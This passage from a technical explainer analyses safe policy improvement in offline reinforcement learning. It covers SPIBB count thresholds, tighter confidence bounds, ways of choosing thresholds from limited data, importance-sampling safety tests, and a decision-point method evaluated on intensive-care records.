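The Weissman-based and original formulas differ only in their logarithms, so the ratio between their thresholds doesn't depend on ζ, γ or V_max. With 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, the Weissman-based threshold is 13.6/24.9, or about 0.55, times the original. The table shows the conversion for a starting threshold of 100, with δ = 0.1 and results rounded up to whole records.

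| Benchmark | Starting threshold | Weissman-based bound | Beta bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100 | 55 | 27 |
| Wet Chicken | 100 | 56 | 28 |
| Resource Gathering | 100 | 8 | 0 |

The reduction is much larger for Resource Gathering because the logarithm in the 2019 formula grows in proportion to the number of states. The last column contains a zero because the starting guarantee is too weak to rule anything out. At a threshold of 100, the 2019 formula allows an L1 error of 2.33, but no L1 error can exceed 2. The beta bound never gives an error above 1, even without any records, so every threshold, including zero, meets the requirement. The same happens on the grid for starting thresholds below 50. Converting a threshold of 20 in this way would free every pair that has any records.

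Wienhöft and colleagues found that SPIBB with the converted thresholds began to improve with less data and reached an optimal policy sooner. Basic RL was unreliable, and its CVaR fell well below the baseline at several dataset sizes on all three benchmarks.

On the grid, SPIBB began to beat the baseline with about half as much data when it used the beta threshold instead of the original one. A pair's count grows in proportion to the amount of data, so a threshold of 27 takes about 27% as much data to reach as one of 100. Even for very large original thresholds, the beta threshold on the grid is only about 0.4 times as large. The observed saving in data is therefore somewhat smaller than the reduction in the threshold. This may be because the pairs become free earlier but with less accurate estimates, so the first changes to the policy improve it less.

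In Resource Gathering, which has four actions, the stated baseline departs from the optimal policy in at most three steps out of 100,000, which leaves almost nothing to improve. Even 8 records of one of its rare actions would take about 800,000 visits to the state. This is hard to reconcile with the faster improvement that Wienhöft and colleagues report on all three benchmarks, and the printed probability may be a mistake.

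### What the 2023 runs can and can't test

All these runs use the same algorithm and differ only in the threshold, so picking 55 and 27 without any theory would have produced the same policies from the same data. The 2019 experiments had already tested thresholds down to 5 on the grid, so it isn't surprising that 27 gave faster improvement than 100 without much loss of safety.

The runs could not have contradicted the new bounds either, because the losses the bounds allow at these thresholds are far larger than any possible on the grid. The runs therefore do not test whether the bounds are correct, and show only that lower thresholds were safe enough on these tasks.

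To test the bound itself, an experiment would need to use a loss that could occur. On the grid, one could set ζ = δ = 0.1, give every pair 12.5 million simulated records as the beta bound requires, and count how often the new policy loses more than 0.1. This would take little computation, because a program can draw the totals for each outcome directly instead of simulating every step. But with such accurate estimates the new policy would almost certainly be close to optimal, so the bound would easily hold here too. A harder test would need processes with many successors per action, where the errors at the later splits of each chain are largest.

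The repetitions do give direct evidence of the chance of failure on a particular task. If none of 1,000 policies falls below the baseline, the probability of such a failure is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, for that process, baseline, threshold and amount of data. A failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring on each data set has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 repetitions, but would appear about 100 times in the 100,000 repetitions of the 2019 experiments.

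## How can a threshold be chosen from the data alone?

Researchers have usually chosen thresholds by measuring how the learned policies perform in the true process. Laroche and colleagues could do this 100,000 times because they had built the process. A user who could do this wouldn't need offline learning. With only the records, a user can derive the threshold from Theorem 2, tune it on another process, or hold back some of the records as a test. On data sets of ordinary size, the threshold from Theorem 2 is so high that the learned policy is just the baseline. Tuning on another process relies on the two processes being similar, which the user can't confirm from the records. The held-back records are rarely enough for a test unless the new policy changes only a few decisions per run.

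### What four thresholds do to one data set

Suppose a process has 25 states and four actions, and the baseline takes the actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05 in every state. The data contain 4,600 steps from about 250 runs. The states fall into five groups of five by how often the runs visited them. For simplicity, the action counts in each state are exactly proportional to the baseline's probabilities.

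| Visits to each state in the group | Records of its four actions |
|---|---|
| 480 | 288, 96, 72, 24 |
| 240 | 144, 48, 36, 12 |
| 120 | 72, 24, 18, 6 |
| 60 | 36, 12, 9, 3 |
| 20 | 12, 4, 3, 1 |

Sorting the 100 state-action pairs by count gives this histogram:

| Records | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 20 |
| 5 to 9 | 10 |
| 10 to 19 | 20 |
| 20 to 49 | 25 |
| 50 or more | 25 |

The next table shows what four thresholds permit. The states that can change are those with at least two free actions, and the "movable probability" is the total probability of the free actions in those states, averaged over all recorded steps. The last column measures risk. It is the probability that the free action with the fewest records in any of these states would have a recorded success rate above 0.6 if its true rate were 0.4.

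| N∧ | Free pairs | States that can change | Movable probability | Fewest records of a free action there | Probability that 0.4 looks better than 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 20 | 98% | 6 | 18% |
| 10 | 70% | 20 | 96% | 12 | 6% |
| 20 | 50% | 15 | 87% | 24 | 2% |
| 50 | 25% | 5 | 50% | 72 | 0.02% |

The share of free pairs understates how much the policy can change, because the free pairs are mostly in frequently visited states. At a threshold of 20, half of the pairs are bootstrapped, yet SPIBB can redistribute 87% of the probability. Lowering the threshold to 10 adds 9 percentage points to that share and nearly triples the risk in the last column.

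A threshold of 20 therefore looks reasonable here, but that judgement depends on the assumed success rates, which cannot be inferred from the counts. If the rare action's true rate were 0.55 instead of 0.4, its estimated rate would exceed 0.6 far more often, and choosing it would do much less harm. If the five states with 60 visits contained the only large improvement, a threshold of 20 would miss it.

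The record counts limit how many thresholds are worth comparing. Any threshold from 37 to 48 gives the same policy, because no state-action pair has between 37 and 47 records. With a threshold above 96, no state has two free actions, so SPIBB returns the baseline. Across all possible thresholds, SPIBB produces at most 12 policies other than the baseline.

### Deriving the threshold from an acceptable loss

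The user can choose ζ and δ and calculate the threshold before looking at the data. This needs no tuning, and the guarantee then holds as stated, apart from the smaller gaps in the 2019 proof. For ζ = δ = 0.1, V_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, the threshold is 32 million. The two-successor beta bound of Wienhöft and colleagues would lower it to 12.5 million, if that bound holds. The largest count in the example is 288, so SPIBB returns the baseline with either threshold.

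Medical records lead to the same result. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) studied a version of SPIBB for several kinds of reward, in which the new policy must do at least as well as the baseline on each. One of their data sets covers 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states and treatments into 25 actions. Survival earns 100, death earns −100, and γ is 0.99. The clinicians' average return is about 65. To guarantee a loss of at most 5 at δ = 0.1, the 2019 formula would require about 68 billion records for every free pair.

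### Choosing the lowest guaranteed loss

A user could also run SPIBB with several thresholds, calculate ζ for each, and keep the one with the lowest ζ. This method accounts for the measured improvement.

The selection has a price. Theorem 2 fails with probability at most δ for one threshold that the user fixed in advance. A user who calculates twenty values of ζ and keeps the lowest relies on whichever of the twenty looks best, and that may be the one that is wrong. Giving each of m candidates a failure probability of δ/m solves this, because the probabilities of failure then add up to at most δ. The formula becomes

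N∧ = [32·V_max² / (ζ²·(1−γ)²)] · log( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S|·m / δ )

which adds log m to the old logarithm. With 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, the logarithm was 24.9, and twenty candidates add 3.0. The required count rises by 12%, from 32 million to about 36 million. With 100 states, the increase is only 4%. The user has to list the candidates before seeing the data, but 26 of them are enough to cover every power of two from 1 to 33 million.

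This correction is needed because the proof bounds the end states of options. An option ends at the next free choice, so a lower threshold makes options stop earlier and in different states. Each candidate threshold therefore needs its own error bounds. If the proof bounded only single steps, one set of error bounds could serve every threshold without the correction.

The method isn't useful on small data sets, even though the correction for comparing several candidates is small. For the four thresholds in the example, the error terms with this correction are 260, 184, 130 and 82. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the measured improvement can't exceed 1, which is too small to affect the ranking. The method therefore always selects the highest threshold, and returning the baseline would be better still.

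The improvement matters only once it exceeds the error term. On the 25-square grid, this takes about 8 million records per free pair for one threshold, or 9 million when the user chooses among twenty thresholds. With fewer records, minimising ζ in effect returns the baseline.

### Tuning on another process

If a simulator or a similar task is available, the user can try many thresholds there and use the best one on the real data. Satija and colleagues did this for the error budget ε, which takes the place of a count threshold in their method. They generated one random grid world of 100 squares with a goal and some pits. They discarded every setting that made the policy worse than the baseline on either reward, and kept the remaining setting with the largest improvement. On 100 other random grids, the failure rate with this setting was below the allowed 10%.

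The tuned setting worked on new grids, but all of them came from the same generator and had the same size, rewards and density of pits. Passing on one grid is also weak evidence of safety, since a setting that fails on 20% of grids has an 80% chance of passing on any given one. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10% would require testing the setting on 29 independently generated grids without a failure.

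Results on less similar tasks suggest that thresholds don't transfer well. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* tests SPIBB with thresholds of 5, 10 and 30 on five Atari video games, where a count includes records from nearly identical situations. The best threshold was 5 in one game, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. The earlier experiments showed that even on one task, the best threshold depends on the amount of data and the quality of the baseline, so a useful simulator has to match the real process in these respects as well.

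The user can also test thresholds by simulation, treating the model estimated from the records as the true process, generating new data sets of the same size from it, and measuring how often each threshold leads to a loss. But this makes low thresholds look too safe. If an action was tried once and happened to succeed, it always succeeds in the estimated model, and so also in the generated data. A policy that relies on that action is then scored as if it never fails, so the method can't detect the errors the threshold is supposed to prevent.

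### Testing a policy on held-back records

Another approach makes no use of Theorem 2. The user computes a policy from one part of the data and estimates its performance from the rest. Since the baseline produced all the records, the estimate has to correct for the difference between the two policies. Importance sampling does this by giving each recorded run a weight:

w = product over all steps of π′(a|s) / π_b(a|s)

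Runs that the new policy would produce more often than the baseline get more weight, and the others get less. The average of each run's weight times its return is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance. This estimate requires no model of the process and, unlike a model-based estimate, no assumption about how well the data cover each state.

A SPIBB policy gives a bootstrapped pair the same probability as the baseline does, so the pair's factor in the importance weight is 1. A free action that the policy drops has a factor of 0, so the whole run gets a weight of 0 and its return does not count toward the estimate. The free action that receives the other free actions' probability has a factor above 1.

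In the example's five busiest states, a threshold of 50 leaves the three most common actions free, with a total probability of 0.95. If the new policy gives all of that probability to the action that had 0.6, the factor is 0.95/0.6 = 1.58. If the new policy gives it all to the action that had 0.2, the factor is 0.95/0.2 = 4.75. The table shows the effect of several such decisions in one run.

| Changed decisions per run | Runs with a nonzero weight, if the favoured action had 0.6 | Largest weight | Runs with a nonzero weight, if it had 0.2 | Largest weight |
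|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 1.6 | 25% | 4.75 |
| 3 | 27% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 107 |
| 9 | 2.1% | 63 | 0.0004% | 1.2 million |

A run in the example has about 18 steps, roughly nine of them in the busiest states. If the new policy favours the most common action, about four of 200 held-back runs would have a nonzero weight. If it favours the action with probability 0.2, almost certainly none would, and the estimate would be zero however good the policy is. The data requirement grows exponentially with the length of the runs, a weakness that Laroche and colleagues also point out.

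### From an estimate to a safety test

An unbiased estimate can still be far too high by chance, so a safety test needs a lower bound. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compares four such bounds on a shortened version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill. The data were 100,000 runs of 20 steps, with returns scaled to between 0 and 1. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion.

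Hoeffding's inequality depends on that largest possible value. At 95% confidence, it gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, which is useless for a quantity that can't be negative. The researchers' method gave a bound of 0.154. It reduces every weighted return above a cap to the cap itself, which can't raise the expected value, so the result is still a valid lower bound. They used one twentieth of the data to choose the cap, about 100 in this case, and the rest to calculate the bound.

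*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turned this into a procedure for choosing policies. It uses a fifth of the runs to find one candidate and the other four fifths to test it. It returns the candidate if the lower bound reaches the required performance, and "No Solution Found" otherwise. The guarantee holds however the user tuned the settings on the first fifth. For SPIBB, the user could therefore pick the threshold by any method, including guesswork, without using the test data.

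Splitting the data limits SPIBB because it shrinks every count. With a fifth of the runs in the example, the actions in the busiest states have about 58, 19, 14 and 5 records. At a threshold of 20, no state has two free actions any longer, and a threshold of 10 frees the same pairs as 50 did on the full data. Passing the test therefore certifies a particular policy, not the threshold used to compute it. Running SPIBB again on all the data with a threshold of 10 would give a different policy, which nobody has tested.

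The strict lower bounds are also very cautious. In a simulation with 100,000 trials, the researchers' bound was never wrong, although it was allowed to be wrong 5% of the time. They therefore offer two approximate alternatives, Student's t-test and a statistical bootstrap, which resamples the data. Both usually give tighter bounds, but can fail with probability above δ. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) proposes approximate bounds based on learned transition models, and likewise gives up strict guarantees to need less data.

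When Laroche and colleagues included a test of this kind in their grid experiments, it performed best with δ = 0.9. At that value, the test may accept a bad policy nine times out of ten, so δ had also become a tuned parameter.

### Why the highest estimate is a poor guide

Skipping the lower bound and keeping the threshold with the highest estimated performance is risky, because the estimates can be implausibly high. Satija and colleagues evaluated policies on the sepsis data with doubly robust estimators, which combine a model's prediction with an importance-sampling correction to reduce the variance. The clinicians' average return was 64.8. A policy learned without safety constraints had an estimated return of 97.7, which would mean that at most about 1% of the patients died, compared with 14% in the records.

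This policy mostly recommended treatments that clinicians had rarely given, with about five records per state on average. In 562 of the 722 states where clinicians usually gave no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the policy prescribed them. Earlier research had found such aggressive recommendations clinically implausible. If policies of this kind receive higher estimates, choosing the threshold with the highest estimate would tend to select a low threshold.

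### Testing several candidates

If a test wrongly accepts a bad policy with probability δ, testing two policies on the same data can raise the probability of a wrong acceptance to 2δ. This is why Thomas and colleagues allow only one candidate policy.

Satija and colleagues adapted the held-back test to several rewards, but they used the same data to test up to ten mixtures of the learned policy and the baseline, then returned the best one that passed. They divided δ among the rewards but not among these candidates. With two rewards and δ = 0.1, the failure probabilities of ten candidates could add up to 1 in the worst case. The true probability of failure is probably much lower because the mixtures are similar, and the observed failure rate on the random grids stayed below 10%. They also compared each policy's lower bound with the baseline's observed average return, which is itself uncertain.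 Averaging (w − 1) times the return avoids this problem, because its expected value is exactly the difference in performance between the two policies.

Dividing δ among the candidates restores the guarantee, but it raises the sample requirement more here than in Theorem 2. By a normal approximation, going from one candidate at δ = 0.05 to ten at 0.005 each takes about two and a half times as many runs for the same margin of error. In Theorem 2, ten candidates raise the requirement by only 9% for the 25-state process, because the factor 2^|S| already makes the logarithm large.

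Because thresholds have a natural order, the user can test the policies one at a time, from the highest threshold to the lowest, each at the full δ. At the first failure, the user stops and keeps the last policy that passed. This procedure can accept a bad policy only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Statisticians call this fixed-sequence testing. It works best when the user allows some loss ζ relative to the baseline. If a policy has to beat the baseline, the first one tested, which is the most cautious, may fail because its improvement is too small to detect, and the procedure then stops at once.

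### Deferring to the baseline except at decision points

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* keeps the count threshold but gets a much smaller bound by changing the rule. An action qualifies if it has at least N∧ records and its estimated value under the baseline is at least as high as the state's average value. States with a qualifying action are called decision points, and there the new policy takes the best one. In all other states it defers to whoever is in charge, such as a physician. The method doesn't need to know the baseline's probabilities. On a grid with 100 squares, SPIBB's worst runs got worse when it had to estimate those probabilities from the data.

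The decision-point method can change the policy in a state with one qualifying action, whereas SPIBB needs two free ones. At a threshold of 50, SPIBB can change the policy in five states of the example and the decision-point method in up to 15, because in ten more states the most common action has enough records and may be better than average.

According to the paper's theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy loses at most

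[V_max / (1−γ)] · √( (1/N∧) · log( C/δ ) )

where C is the number of pairs with at least N∧ records. (The last line of the proof has 2N∧ in place of N∧, which doesn't follow from the line before.) As in the first theorem for Soft-SPIBB, judging actions by the baseline's own values avoids the term 2^|S|. The theorem's count should be the number of runs that contain the pair, since the proof uses only one return from each run. An action that occurs 50 times in five runs provides five independent returns.

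The proof doesn't account for C depending on the same data as the estimates. Replacing C with |S|·|A| removes this dependence and increases the bound only slightly. In the example, at a threshold of 50, the replacement raises C from 25 to 100 and the bound from 6.6 to 7.4. The paper attributes the bound's advantage over SPIBB's to C, but most of it comes from the absence of the 2^|S| term and a smaller constant.

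With |S|·|A| in the logarithm, the user can also compare any number of thresholds without dividing δ among them. Each pair has one error bound that depends only on its own count, and these bounds can hold for all pairs at once, so the guarantee covers every threshold simultaneously. The rest of the proof treats the counts as fixed, as the 2019 proof does. If it holds, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 at 90% confidence requires about 276,000 runs per qualifying pair.

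This is less than a hundredth of SPIBB's 32 million, but still far more than most data sets contain. The paper's clinical test used the histories of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure: 500 for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for the final evaluation. Because the patients' measurements are continuous, the method counted records of similar patients. The researchers tried thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 and reported results for 50. The resulting policy deferred to the physicians more than 95% of the time, so a physician could review its few recommendations quickly. It was the only method tested that was estimated to outperform the physicians.

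That result is a doubly robust estimate. To compute it, the researchers also had to estimate the physicians' policy, and they expect the estimates to be imperfect in parts of the data. The theorem adds no assurance at this threshold, because with 50 records, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the formula for separate states allows a loss of 4.3 times V_max even if only one pair qualifies.
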